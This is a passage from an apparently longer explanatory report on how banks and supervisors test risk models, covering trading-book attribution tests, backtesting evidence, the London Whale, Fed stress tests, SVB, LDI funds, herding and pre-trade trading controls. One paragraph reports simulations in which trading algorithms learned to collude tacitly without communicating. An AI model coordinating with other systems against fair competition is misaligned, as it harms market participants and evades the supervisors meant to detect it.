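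For a factor that fails, such as the interest premium on an obscure company's bonds, the bank calculates the loss in a stress scenario at least as severe as the ES calibration. It then combines these losses with little credit for diversification:

Total = √[(0.6 × sum of losses)² + 0.64 × sum of squared losses]

Ten such factors, each with a loss of $1m, add about $6.5m to the requirement, compared with $3.2m if the factors were independent and $10m if they all moved together. A more lenient formula applies to some risks specific to one company.

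If the supervisor rejects the bank's scenario, the bank has to use the maximum possible loss. This is the whole value of a bond that the bank owns, but a share that the bank has sold short has no maximum loss because its price can rise without limit. This fallback is a true worst-case bound and is used only for risks that nobody can model acceptably.

### Checking that the model describes the right portfolio

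A desk's risk model usually simplifies the portfolio, for example by representing 40 bonds of different maturities with six interest rates. The profit-and-loss attribution test measures how much this simplification changes the desk's calculated profit. Each day, the bank uses the actual market moves to calculate the desk's profit twice, once with the risk model and once with the pricing systems behind its reported results.

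The Basel Committee's test compares the two series over 250 days with two statistics. The Spearman correlation measures how closely the two series agree when each ranks the days from worst to best. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of profits, regardless of the order of the days. A desk is in the green zone if the correlation is above 0.80 and the gap is below 0.09. It is in the red zone, and must use the standardised approach, if the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12. Any other desk is in the amber zone, which adds a capital surcharge.

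The two statistics catch different errors. A model that reports every profit and loss at half its true size ranks the days perfectly, but it fails because the gap between the distributions is about 0.16 if profits and losses follow a bell curve. If a model instead produces profits and losses of the right sizes on the wrong days, there is no gap between the distributions, but the correlation is near zero.

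Neither statistic measures how well a model forecasts. A model could reproduce yesterday's profit to the dollar from yesterday's prices and still fail to predict tomorrow's volatility.

### How reliable have banks' models been?

Studies of banks' reported figures suggest that incentives distort them. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, used quarterly data on large banks in the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2012. They treated exceptions, which are losses larger than the bank had forecast, as a sign that it had reported too little risk. A fall in a bank's equity led to substantially more exceptions in the following quarter, and the effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress. Since a weakened bank might also face more volatile markets, they ran a second test using a discontinuity in the Basel penalties, which changes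 how much a bank gains from under-reporting. That evidence also pointed to deliberate under-reporting. Exceptions revealed the problem only after the losses had occurred.

Credit models have a similar record. Germany let banks move their loans to model-based capital requirements in stages from 2007, so the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under standard rules. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) compared the two groups. The default rates that banks estimated for regulatory purposes were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Loans under the banks' own models defaulted more often, even though they had lower capital requirements. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. This is strong evidence that the regulatory estimates were too low, but it concerns lending,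 where supervisors had no daily backtest.

JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses of 2012 show how much damage a model change can do. The bank's Chief Investment Office held huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when borrowers get into financial trouble, and was exceeding its VaR limit. At the end of January, the bank switched the office to a new VaR model. The office's VaR fell from $132m to $66m almost overnight, according to a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, and the traders then enlarged their positions. The losses reached about $6.2bn.

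JPMorgan's own task force reported in 2013 that the new model ran on spreadsheets, with staff copying data between them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the volatility estimate. The bank returned to the old model in May and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67m to $129m. By then the new model had been in use for only about 70 trading days, and a correct model would average 0.7 exceptions over that period. A backtest on so few days would have been a poor way to find the error, but a comparison with the old model showed a halving of risk that needed an explanation.

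### Internal models, standard formulas and the US proposal

One response to this record is to limit how much capital a bank can save by using its own models. The final Basel package, which Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* compares across the EU, UK and US, does this with an output floor. Capital requirements depend on a bank's total risk-weighted assets, and once the floor is fully phased in, that total can't fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approaches would give. If the standardised approaches give $100bn and the bank's models give $60bn, the bank has to use $72.5bn. The floor limits how far an optimistic model can lower capital requirements, but it doesn't test whether the standardised approaches measure risk accurately.

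US agencies proposed a stricter approach for lending on 19 March 2026, after widespread opposition stopped their 2023 version. *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026), a staff memo to the Federal Reserve's board, explains that the largest banks would stop using internal models to calculate capital for credit and operational risk. The staff argue that standard formulas are simpler and treat banks more consistently. An output floor would then have no model results to limit in those areas. Other countries that follow the Basel standards still allow internal models for credit risk, according to ISDA's *Basel III Endgame Trading and Capital Markets Impact 2026 Update* (2026).

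Banks could still use their own market-risk models, but the standardised approach would become the default. To use a model, a trading desk would need prior approval and would have to pass quarterly attribution tests and backtests, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). LSEG's *Regulators reassessing the FRTB internal models approach* reports that early trials suggest Basel's attribution test and its requirement for real prices are costly and often save a bank little capital.

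The US proposal has a "Type A" category for hard-to-model factors whose data meet the quality principles. Risk managers quoted in *FRTB models find salvation in US Basel III proposal* said the proposal's changes to the attribution test and the treatment of hard-to-model factors made internal models viable for US banks.

Three industry associations, ISDA, SIFMA and IIF, argue in *ISDA SIFMA IIF Respond to 2026 US Basel III Proposal* (2026) that capital should follow economic risk, and that formulas which give too little credit for hedges make it more expensive for companies to protect themselves against price moves. They also want banks to treat Type A factors entirely within the ES model, which would recognise more diversification. In their survey of the eight US banks that regulators class as important to the global financial system, market-risk requirements would rise by 89% from current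 levels if every desk used the standardised approach, but by 30% if desks with current model approvals kept using models.

Together, those figures imply that the requirement with models is about 69% of the fully standardised one, slightly below a 72.5% floor if that floor applied to market risk alone. The associations attribute the difference to better measurement of hedges. Some of it could instead reflect the optimism that Begley and colleagues found. The survey can't show which explanation is right because it compares two calculated requirements with each other, not with actual losses.

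Standard formulas give a bank a reason to buy the riskier of two bonds with the same risk weight, because it pays more interest. They also cause every bank to miss the same risks. Using a model for everyday measurement, with a capital floor, seems better. The model can account for hedges that reduce risk, and the floor limits how much the bank gains from claiming hedges that don't.

Comments on the US proposal closed on 18 June 2026. Mayer Brown expected a final rule later in the year (*US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements*, 2026), but the agencies do not appear to have adopted one by early December. The trade associations have asked for the rule to start no earlier than January 2028. The UK published its final rules in January 2026 and has already proposed softening them. *FRTB regulation* (Pithia and Lagan, 2026) reports that the Prudential Regulation Authority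 wants to extend the monitoring period for its attribution test to three years.

### When the model keeps changing

All these tests assume that the bank is still using the model that earned the good record. Suppose a bank forecasts VaR with a neural network and retrains it every month. The 250-day backtest then covers about twelve versions, with roughly 21 days for each. A version that correctly covers 99% of days has an 81% chance of no exceptions in 21 days, but one that covers only 95% still has a 34% chance. The latest version's own record therefore provides little evidence of its accuracy.

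The bank could test the latest version of its model on the past 250 days, but it has probably fitted the model to those same days. For example, if a crude model sets VaR equal to the third-largest loss of the past 250 days, the bank will find exactly two exceptions in that period, however badly the model forecasts later losses.

A fairer method is to replay history in order. The bank trains the network on data up to the end of January, tests it on February, adds February to the training data, tests it on March, and so on. These are real forecasts, but the test is fair only if the bank fixes the retraining procedure in advance. If it tries five designs that each cover 98% of days, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one lands in the green zone is about 94%. Designs tested on the same portfolio tend to fail on the same days, so the true chance is lower, but choosing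 the design with the best result still makes the backtest look better than it should.

Basel requires banks to validate their models at least once a year, update their data at least every three months, and get a supervisor's approval before any significant change to a model. The update and approval rules are compatible for a traditional model, but a routine update might change a neural network enough to need approval. The rules set no numerical threshold for a significant change.

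Banning frequent retraining would be a mistake, because a model that adapts within weeks of a jump in volatility will be safer than one updated only at its annual review. The Basel Committee allows supervisors to let desks keep their models during a severe market upheaval, provided the models adapt as quickly as practicable.

A bank could instead run the old and new versions side by side and use the higher capital figure until the new version has its own track record. At JPMorgan, this would have kept the VaR at $132m rather than $66m. But a bank that retrains monthly and runs each version in parallel for a year would have about a dozen versions running at once, and the highest of a dozen forecasts will usually be too high.

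## What does passing a stress test show?

Backtesting compares a loss forecast with actual past losses. A stress test uses models to estimate a bank's losses and remaining capital in a hypothetical severe recession or market crash. A bank that passes would have enough capital left in that scenario, provided the models are right.

A stress test is useful because its scenario can be far worse than anything in the past year's data. But a pass is weak evidence about scenarios the testers did not choose. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, comfortably passed Europe's 2011 test and needed a rescue three months later. Firms that each pass can also still bring a market down if they all sell at once.

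### From a scenario to a capital buffer

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2007–09 crisis, requires the Federal Reserve to run annual stress tests on banks with at least $250bn in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that banks with $100bn to $250bn generally take part every other year. The 2026 test therefore covered 32 banks, compared with 22 in 2025.

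The scenario has 28 economic and financial variables. The Fed chooses a path for unemployment first and then sets most of the other variables to fit a recession of that size. In the 2026 scenario, which the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised in February, unemployment rises by about 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10%. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden shock to market prices and the default of their largest trading partner.

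The Fed then uses its own models, not the banks', to project each bank's losses and income over nine quarters. The main result is the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which is roughly the money shareholders have invested plus retained profits, as a share of risk-weighted assets.

Suppose a bank has $128bn of CET1 capital and $1,000bn of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12.8%. In the stress scenario, it has $42bn of earnings before losses and $70bn of losses. Ignoring tax and any change in risk-weighted assets, its capital falls to $100bn and its ratio to 10%. That is well above the 4.5% minimum, so the bank passes in the usual sense.

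The 2.8-point fall also helps set the bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it needs on top of the minimum:

Buffer = starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio + four quarters of planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets

If the bank plans $7bn of dividends, its buffer is 3.5% and its total requirement is 8%, before any surcharge for the largest banks. The buffer can't be less than 2.5%. A bank whose ratio falls below its total requirement faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. A bank with a bad result therefore needs more capital to avoid these limits, even if it passes.

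### What the 2026 test found

The 32 banks together lost nearly $708bn in the scenario, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Their combined CET1 ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2% before recovering to 12.7%. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the drop was the smallest since the Fed reformed the test in 2020.

The scenario was harsher than the previous year's in some respects and milder in others:

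| Variable | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in economic output | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
| Fall in share prices | 50% | 58% |
| Fall in 10-year government bond yield | 3.3 points, to 1.0% | 1.8 points, to 2.3% |

Projected loan losses rose compared with 2025, because banks had lent more and the scenario was harder on commercial property and corporate debt. Higher projected interest income more than offset these higher losses. Some of that income came from the scenario's higher interest rates, but some came from the design of the Fed's models, which project more income in a recession for banks that have recently earned more.

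A good year for banks can therefore improve their stress test results even if they would earn no more in a real recession. In a 2025 memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues), Fed staff had already proposed reducing this sensitivity. But the Fed used largely unchanged models in 2026 because the proposed changes were still out for public comment.

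The 2026 test gave the public information about the banks but did not change any bank's capital buffer, because the Fed's board had voted in February to keep existing buffers until 2027. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said the delay would let the Fed "correct any deficiencies" in the models after hearing from the public.

### Asking a model about conditions it has never seen

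Good stress scenarios deliberately describe rare conditions, so the models that estimate losses under them have little relevant data. Any model has this problem, but it is harder to see in a learned one.

Suppose a bank fits a loan-default model to years in which unemployment never exceeded 7%. A simple regression might estimate that the default rate rises by half a percentage point for each extra point of unemployment. If 2.5% of borrowers default at 7% unemployment, the regression predicts 4% at 10%. That prediction may be wrong, but a reviewer can see how it was calculated. A tree ensemble has no splits above 7% unemployment, so it will still predict about 2.5%. On $500bn of loans, with the bank losing 60% of each defaulted loan, the two models' predicted losses differ by $4.5bn.

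Adding more extreme data can make a learned model's predictions worse. US unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020, but government payments and pauses on loan repayments kept many borrowers from defaulting. A model fitted mainly to recent years could therefore predict few defaults at very high unemployment, even when borrowers have no such support.

A bank can look for this fault with an out-of-time test on the worst episode. If a model fitted without data from 2007–10 badly underestimates losses in those years, the bank has little reason to trust it in the next crisis. The bank can also require that predicted defaults never fall as unemployment rises, or set a minimum loss for each type of loan. Both measures use human judgement where data are missing, which seems right when the predictions would otherwise depend on arbitrary features of the fitting procedure.

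For learned trading models, the result also depends on the date, because the Fed applies its market shock to the positions a bank held on a single day. If a model's positions that day would profit from a falling market, the test could show a gain from a crash, while a test a week later could show a large loss. The worst position the model is permitted to take therefore matters as well as its current one.

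In the UK, the PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) changed the standard for managing stress-test models. Banks with permission to use internal capital models now assess their stress-test models against SS1/23, the general statement on model risk. Other firms continue to use SS3/18, an older statement written for stress-test models. The PRA presented the change as a way to remove duplication. The change applies the same expectations to a bank's stress-test models as to its other models, including expectations on dynamic recalibration, but doesn't require evidence that the stress-test models would have predicted a past crisis.

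### Starting from failure

In an ordinary stress test, someone picks a scenario and calculates the loss. A reverse stress test starts with failure, such as running out of capital or being unable to repay depositors, and looks for scenarios that would cause it. UK rules require banks to run reverse stress tests, and US agencies recommended them in 2012 guidance.

Suppose a bank has $10bn of capital above its minimum. It loses $150m for every 1% fall in house prices and, because it owns many long-term bonds, $4bn for every one-percentage-point rise in long-term interest rates. It counts gains and losses from both in its capital. In the 2026 scenario, house prices fall by 30%, so the bank loses $4.5bn, but long-term rates fall by 1.8 percentage points, so it gains $7.2bn. Together, these two changes add $2.7bn to its capital.

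A reverse stress test would look for every combination in which losses reach $10bn:

0.15 × fall in house prices (%) + 4 × rise in rates (points) = 10

A rise of 2.5 points in interest rates is enough, even if house prices don't fall at all. The bank can also look for the most likely way to fail. If the moves are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the size of each move in the most likely failure is:

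Moveᵢ = *K* × *w*ᵢ × σᵢ² ÷ Σⱼ(*w*ⱼ² × σⱼ²)

Here *K* is the loss that causes failure, *w*ᵢ is the loss per unit of move *i*, and σᵢ is that move's standard deviation. With standard deviations of 10% for house prices and one percentage point for interest rates, the most likely failure combines an 8% fall in house prices with a 2.2-point rise in rates. This is very different from the Fed's scenario but resembles 2022, when the yield on 10-year US government bonds rose by nearly 2.4 points.

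The formula works only if losses rise in proportion to each move. A learned model rarely behaves so simply, so the bank has to search for large losses by running the model on many combinations of moves and moving towards those with larger losses. The search can find combinations that no committee would have suggested. It can also find combinations for which the model's estimates are nonsense, so people have to check whether each apparent failure could happen. If the search finds no failure, it may have missed one, unless it covered every case in a stated set.

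### Failures that stress tests missed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee US mortgages, met a stress-based capital requirement from 2002. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, calculated whether each could survive ten years of severe credit losses and interest-rate moves. Both still met the requirement in 2008. The government took control of them that September and eventually put in about $190bn.

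Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, examined how the regulator's model treated 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. The regulator never updated the model's design or parameters while the rule was in force, even as mortgage lending changed. The scenario's path for house prices was also far too mild. Frame and colleagues found that each fault alone led to a substantial underestimate of losses in the housing bust, so correcting only one would not have fixed the test.

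The regulator had published the whole model in a formal rule. It had to publish a proposal and invite comments before changing the model, which made regular updates slow and unattractive. The companies could also see exactly which mortgages needed little capital.

Dexia's failure had more to do with a loss of funding, a risk the test left out. In July 2011 the European Banking Authority projected that Dexia's core capital ratio would be 10.4% in the test's adverse scenario, more than twice the 5% pass mark. By October, Dexia could no longer fund itself. Belgium bought its Belgian retail bank for €4bn, and three governments agreed to guarantee up to €90bn of its borrowing.

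Dexia had relied heavily on short-term borrowing to fund long-term bonds, and lenders withdrew as doubts grew about government debt in the euro area. The 2011 stress test measured banks' capital but not their ability to replace lenders who left. It also applied market-price losses to government bonds in banks' trading books but not to the larger holdings they intended to keep. The projected capital ratio could therefore be correct under the test's rules even though investors could learn little from it about whether Dexia would survive the autumn.

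Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209bn in assets, failed in March 2023 before taking the Fed's stress test. Under the rules for growing banks, its first supervisory test was not due until 2024. Taking the test earlier might not have helped, because the severe scenario for 2022 kept short-term interest rates near zero. The Fed instead raised them above 4% by December, and the bank's long-term bonds lost much of their value. At the end of the year, the bank had unrealised losses of about $15bn on bonds it planned to keep until they matured. The capital rules did not count those losses, which were almost as large as the bank's entire equity of about $16bn.

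On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42bn from Silicon Valley Bank, and they asked for about $100bn more the next day. Managers should have been able to see the risk in the bank's own models, but they had changed an assumption. The Fed's review of the failure, published that April, found that in 2022 the bank began to assume depositors would stay longer, which made its interest-rate risk appear smaller without reducing it.

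Interest rates also fall in the Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario. The Fed notes that some banks' bonds gain value in this scenario and that these gains count towards capital. A recession with falling rates is plausible, but a test with only that scenario is badly suited to finding banks that, like Silicon Valley Bank, are vulnerable to rising rates.

British pension funds faced a similar danger in 2022, and borrowing made it worse. Many used liability-driven investment (LDI), a strategy in which a fund borrows to buy long-term UK government bonds, or gilts, so that its assets move in line with the pensions it has promised. Suppose an LDI fund has £25 of its own money, borrows £75 and buys £100 of 20-year gilts that make a single payment at the end. If yields rise from 3% to 4%, the gilts lose about £18, leaving the fund with £7. If yields rise to 4.5%, the gilts lose about £25, which is all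 of the fund's own money.

The Bank of England reviewed LDI funds in 2018 and judged that they could meet the cash demands from a one-percentage-point rise in yields. After the government announced large unfunded tax cuts on 23 September 2022, 30-year yields rose by more than that within days. The funds sold gilts to reduce their borrowing, which pushed prices down further and forced more sales. The Bank stepped in on 28 September and bought £19.3bn of gilts over the next two and a half weeks.

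In March 2023 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise in gilt yields of about 2.5 points, with an extra margin for everyday moves. To meet that standard, the fund in the example would need at least £38 of its own money for every £100 of gilts. After war broke out between Israel, the United States and Iran in 2026, 10-year gilt yields rose by 0.74 points. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), LDI funds remained resilient. This is good evidence that the funds are safer than in 2022, but the rise was much smaller than the one they are supposed to withstand.

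### Should a supervisor publish its stress-test models?

In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing its models in full, including their equations, variables and coefficients. It would also invite comments each year on the scenarios and any material change to the models. Bank trade groups had sued the Fed in December 2024 to demand more openness.

The board approved the plan on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules largely follow the proposals, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. From 2028, the Fed will base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two results. The Fed expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

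The best argument for disclosure is that these models determine how much capital private companies need, and outsiders can find mistakes in them. For example, when the Fed published its proposed 2026 scenarios for comment, one respondent could not reproduce the values from the documentation of its economic model, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026). Aiken and colleagues add that banks could plan better if they knew how a new business would affect their buffers, and that investors could judge banks' risks more accurately.

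The objection is that banks can also use the models to reduce measured risk without reducing real risk. Suppose the Fed's model projects losses of 4% on one type of loan and 6% on another, but both would really lose 6%. A bank that moves $50bn from the second type to the first cuts its projected losses by $1bn without changing its real losses. With a published neural network, the bank could also calculate how each detail of a loan affects the projected loss, then look for the loans whose losses the network most underestimates.

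The staff memo acknowledges two related drawbacks. Banks may copy the Fed's models, creating a "model monoculture" in which they all miss the same risks. The Fed may also be slow to change its models while risks build up in areas given little weight in the test. The second is close to what happened with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

The Fed's proposal handled updates better than the old mortgage rule. It defined a model change as a new model or "a conceptual change to an existing model", so refitting the same model to new data should not need a round of comments. The Fed could therefore keep its parameters current, which the mortgage regulator failed to do. But a new danger often requires a new kind of model. A change would be material if it could move any bank's projected CET1 ratio by 0.2 percentage points or more, or all banks' ratios by an average of 0.1 points. If the Fed wanted to add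 the risk of sudden deposit withdrawals after a case like Silicon Valley Bank, it would probably have to publish the change and wait for comments.

Comments may also push scenarios to be milder, since that benefits banks. The Fed received only five comments on its 2026 scenarios, one of which called the severe scenario and market shock "overly severe and implausible". The final scenarios were still very similar to the proposed ones, so there is little sign so far that comments have made the scenarios milder.

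Michael Barr, who cast the vote against the final rules, warned that they would weaken the test and make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, proposes using the test as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses instead of using it to set capital requirements. That would give banks less reason to game the test, but they would no longer have to hold capital based on the result.

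The mortgage case is stronger evidence against leaving a model unchanged than against publishing it. Publication is defensible if the supervisor refits the model regularly and keeps some shocks that banks can't prepare for. The final rules include a small step in this direction. The largest trading banks will face two market shocks each year, and the Fed will use whichever produces the larger loss.

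### When every firm passes and the market still fails

Most stress tests treat one firm at a time and take market prices as given. The LDI crisis showed that this can be misleading, because the funds' own sales helped cause the losses.

Suppose ten funds each own $1bn of the same share and have $120m of capital, enough to survive a 12% fall. Each fund's risk rules make it sell half its position if the price falls by 5%, and every $1bn of sales pushes the price down by another two percentage points. Suppose the price then falls by 6%. If only one fund sells, the price falls by one more point, and the fund loses about $68m. If all ten sell, the price falls by ten more points, and each loses about $135m. That is more than their capital, so all ten fail, even though each passed its own stress test for a 12% fall.

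Something like this happened in August 2007 to funds that used computer models to pick shares. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, reconstructed the events with a simple strategy that bought shares that had recently done badly and sold those that had done well. It lost 6.85% in the three days from 7 August and gained 5.92% on the fourth. They argued that one or more large funds had quickly sold holdings similar to those of other funds, which forced those funds to sell too. Funds that had borrowed to enlarge their positions lost several times as much, and those that sold on the third day missed the recovery.

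Hedge funds still crowd into similar trades. After the war began in 2026, some closed gilt positions that many funds held, and hedge funds' net borrowing against gilts fell by 21%, or £19bn, according to the Bank of England. The market coped, but the Bank warned that a small number of funds were using similar strategies in several countries.

Learned models could make this problem worse, because firms may fit them to the same price history or build them on the same vendor's model. If ten trading models each sell on one day in ten, independently of one another, eight or more will sell on the same day less than once in two million days. But if they all follow the same signal on half of all days, selling on a tenth of those days, and act independently on the rest, all ten will sell together on about one day in twenty. Each model still sells on one day in ten, so the two cases look the same in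 any single model's record.

Adding more firms doesn't solve this. If each firm's loss has a standard deviation of σ and every pair of losses has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average loss across *N* firms is:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *N*)

If each firm's loss has standard deviation σ and the losses are uncorrelated, the average loss across 1,000 firms has a standard deviation of about 3% of σ. If the losses have a pairwise correlation of 0.25, it never falls below 50% of σ, however many firms there are. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a related result for AI agents built on the same underlying model, which is that adding agents cannot reduce expected shortfall below a certain level. They conclude that authorities would have to limit dependence on any one model in advance, because monitoring cannot remove the common risk. Their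 numbers are illustrative, and it is not yet known how much real trading models have in common.

The experimental evidence on whether AI traders herd is mixed. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a classic experiment with language models in place of people. Each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and buys, sells or does nothing. Because the price already reflects the earlier trades, the rational choice in the basic version is usually to follow the private hint. The language models made the rational choice in roughly 61–97% of cases, depending on the model and set-up, while finance professionals did so about half the time. But the models could be led to herd when instructions to maximise profit made herding the rational choice.

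This is some evidence that language models are less prone than people to follow a crowd. It doesn't settle the question for real markets, because the experiment gave each trader its own hint. Ten banks using the same model on the same news would have nearly the same information and could all sell at once without copying one another.

Trading algorithms that learn by trial and error may also coordinate without any agreement. In simulations in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), such algorithms learned to trade less aggressively against one another without communicating, and earned higher profits than under competition. This behaviour is closer to collusion than to panic selling, but supervisors would have trouble finding either by testing one algorithm alone.

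In the UK, a committee of MPs called on the Bank of England to run AI-specific stress tests. In the Bank's reply of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. She wrote that the Bank was analysing scenarios for AI investment and adoption to inform its wider stress tests. It was also working with authorities abroad on simulations of when AI trading agents would herd and how to prevent it, perhaps by building public policy aims into the agents' goals. She did not commit the Bank to a separate AI stress test.

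The Bank's other work suggests why it did not see the matter as urgent. In its March record, the Bank found little evidence that firms used advanced AI in core trading or lending decisions, partly because firms thought the systems were too hard to interpret and predict. It expected the risk to grow, possibly quickly, and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

The Bank already tests firms together. In a system-wide exercise that ended in 2024, it gave about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms the same market shock and asked what each would do. It then examined how their actions would affect one another and asked them to respond again to the worsened conditions. It is now running a similar exercise on private lending and investment. These exercises depend on people describing how they would react, which is difficult when a learned model makes the decision.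 Supervisors could instead ask firms to run their trading models on the same simulated prices, feed the resulting trades back into those prices, and repeat until the selling stops or the capital runs out.

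## Which rules cap losses whatever the model decides?

To stress-test a learned trading model, a firm has to estimate what the model will do in a crisis. Some rules don't depend on that estimate because they set hard limits on the orders a firm can send, the positions it can hold or the amount it can borrow.

These limits are the closest thing in financial regulation to a worst-case bound, but most cap size rather than losses. In 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460m through an account with a $2m position limit, because no software enforced the limit.

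### Checks before an order reaches the market

The main US rule is the Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange, for themselves or for customers. Before then, some brokers let customers trade under the broker's name with no checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720m.

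Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker needs controls reasonably designed to reject, before the trade, any order that would take a customer or the broker itself over a pre-set credit or capital threshold. They should also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size. The broker must manage these financial controls itself, and its chief executive certifies every year that they comply.

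The SEC's market access rule sets no dollar figure for a broker's capital threshold. Its *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) leave the threshold to the broker's "reasonable business judgment", though the broker should be able to show that it meaningfully limits exposure. A broker with $50m of capital would struggle to defend a $1bn threshold, but two similar brokers might reasonably choose $20m and $40m. The rule covers shares and share options but not ordinary futures. In examinations summarised in *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, found that some firms had set no pre-trade order limits or capital thresholds.

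The EU's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires a firm to set limits before it deploys a trading algorithm, including on the algorithm's positions and on the price, value and number of its orders. If a strategy executes more than a set number of times in a row, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm must also test once a year whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

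RTS 6 also requires a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders. It doesn't reverse trades already executed, so if a faulty model has built up a $100m position, the firm still holds all of it and somebody has to decide how to close it.

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) explains how the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, expects firms to apply these rules. The briefing is not binding. It distinguishes soft blocks, which warn a trader, from hard blocks, which the trader can't override or get around by splitting an order. When software splits a large order into many small ones, the firm should check their running total as well as the size of each.

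The briefing also covers firms that use neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders, often with no person involved. ESMA expects these firms to set their limits with the full range of possible signals in mind, which almost means setting them for the worst position the model could take. It says firms should consider new tests after changes such as retraining a machine learning component, and warns that small recalibrations can add up, as they can in credit models. The AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk, so the constraints on these systems come mainly from these trading rules.

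The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises trading firms there, examined ten of them for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, but some tested their algorithms in too narrow a range of simulated markets. The FCA used attestations, which are formal assurances from a firm, to make sure two of the ten improved, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Grant Thornton's *Your guide to this week in regulation* (2026) reports that the FCA has since found weak testing of trading algorithms at individual wholesale banks too. The FCA's review covered only ten firms and did not discuss AI separately, but it suggests that firms find it easier to limit an algorithm than to predict its behaviour.

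### Caps on positions and borrowing

Position limits cap how much of a contract one trader can hold. US federal limits cover futures on 25 physical commodities, such as wheat and crude oil. Close to delivery, the limits are generally no higher than a quarter of the estimated supply available. They are mainly meant to stop a trader from cornering the market, so regulators base them on the market's size. A trader can therefore stay within the limit and still hold a position large enough to bankrupt them.

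The leverage ratio caps the size of a whole bank. The Basel minimum is 3%, so a bank with $30bn of eligible capital can have exposures of up to $1,000bn. A 3% fall in the value of everything the bank owns would still use up all its capital.

Under the leverage ratio, a bank needs as much capital for a government bond as for a loan of the same size to a struggling company. If this ratio is the requirement that limits the bank, the bank has a reason to sell the bond and make the loan. US agencies eased the ratio for the largest banks in November 2025, partly because it discouraged those banks from holding and trading government bonds. For the banks' parent companies, the agencies replaced a fixed buffer of two percentage points with one equal to half of each company's surcharge for systemic importance.

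### How a clearing house sets margin

A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a contract and pays one if the other can't. It collects each day's losses from its members in cash. If a member stops paying, the clearing house can lose more money until it closes the member's positions, which usually takes at least a day or two. Initial margin is collateral the member provides in advance to cover those losses.

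One common way to set margin is to revalue the whole portfolio under a grid of price and volatility moves and charge the largest loss. SPAN, which the Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced in 1988, uses 16 scenarios. Many clearing houses now replay several years of past market moves instead.

Suppose the firm in the earlier index example is $100m long and has also sold a put option on another $100m of the index. The option lets its buyer sell the index to the firm at today's price in 25 trading days, so the firm loses if the index falls. With daily volatility of 1% and no interest, the standard Black–Scholes formula values the option at about $2.0m. The clearing house then recalculates the value of both positions for ten combinations of moves, which gives these profits and losses in millions of dollars:

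| Volatility | Index −10% | −5% | No change | +5% | +10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | −18.0 | −8.0 | +1.0 | +7.0 | +12.0 |
| Doubles | −18.7 | −9.9 | −2.0 | +4.9 | +11.0 |

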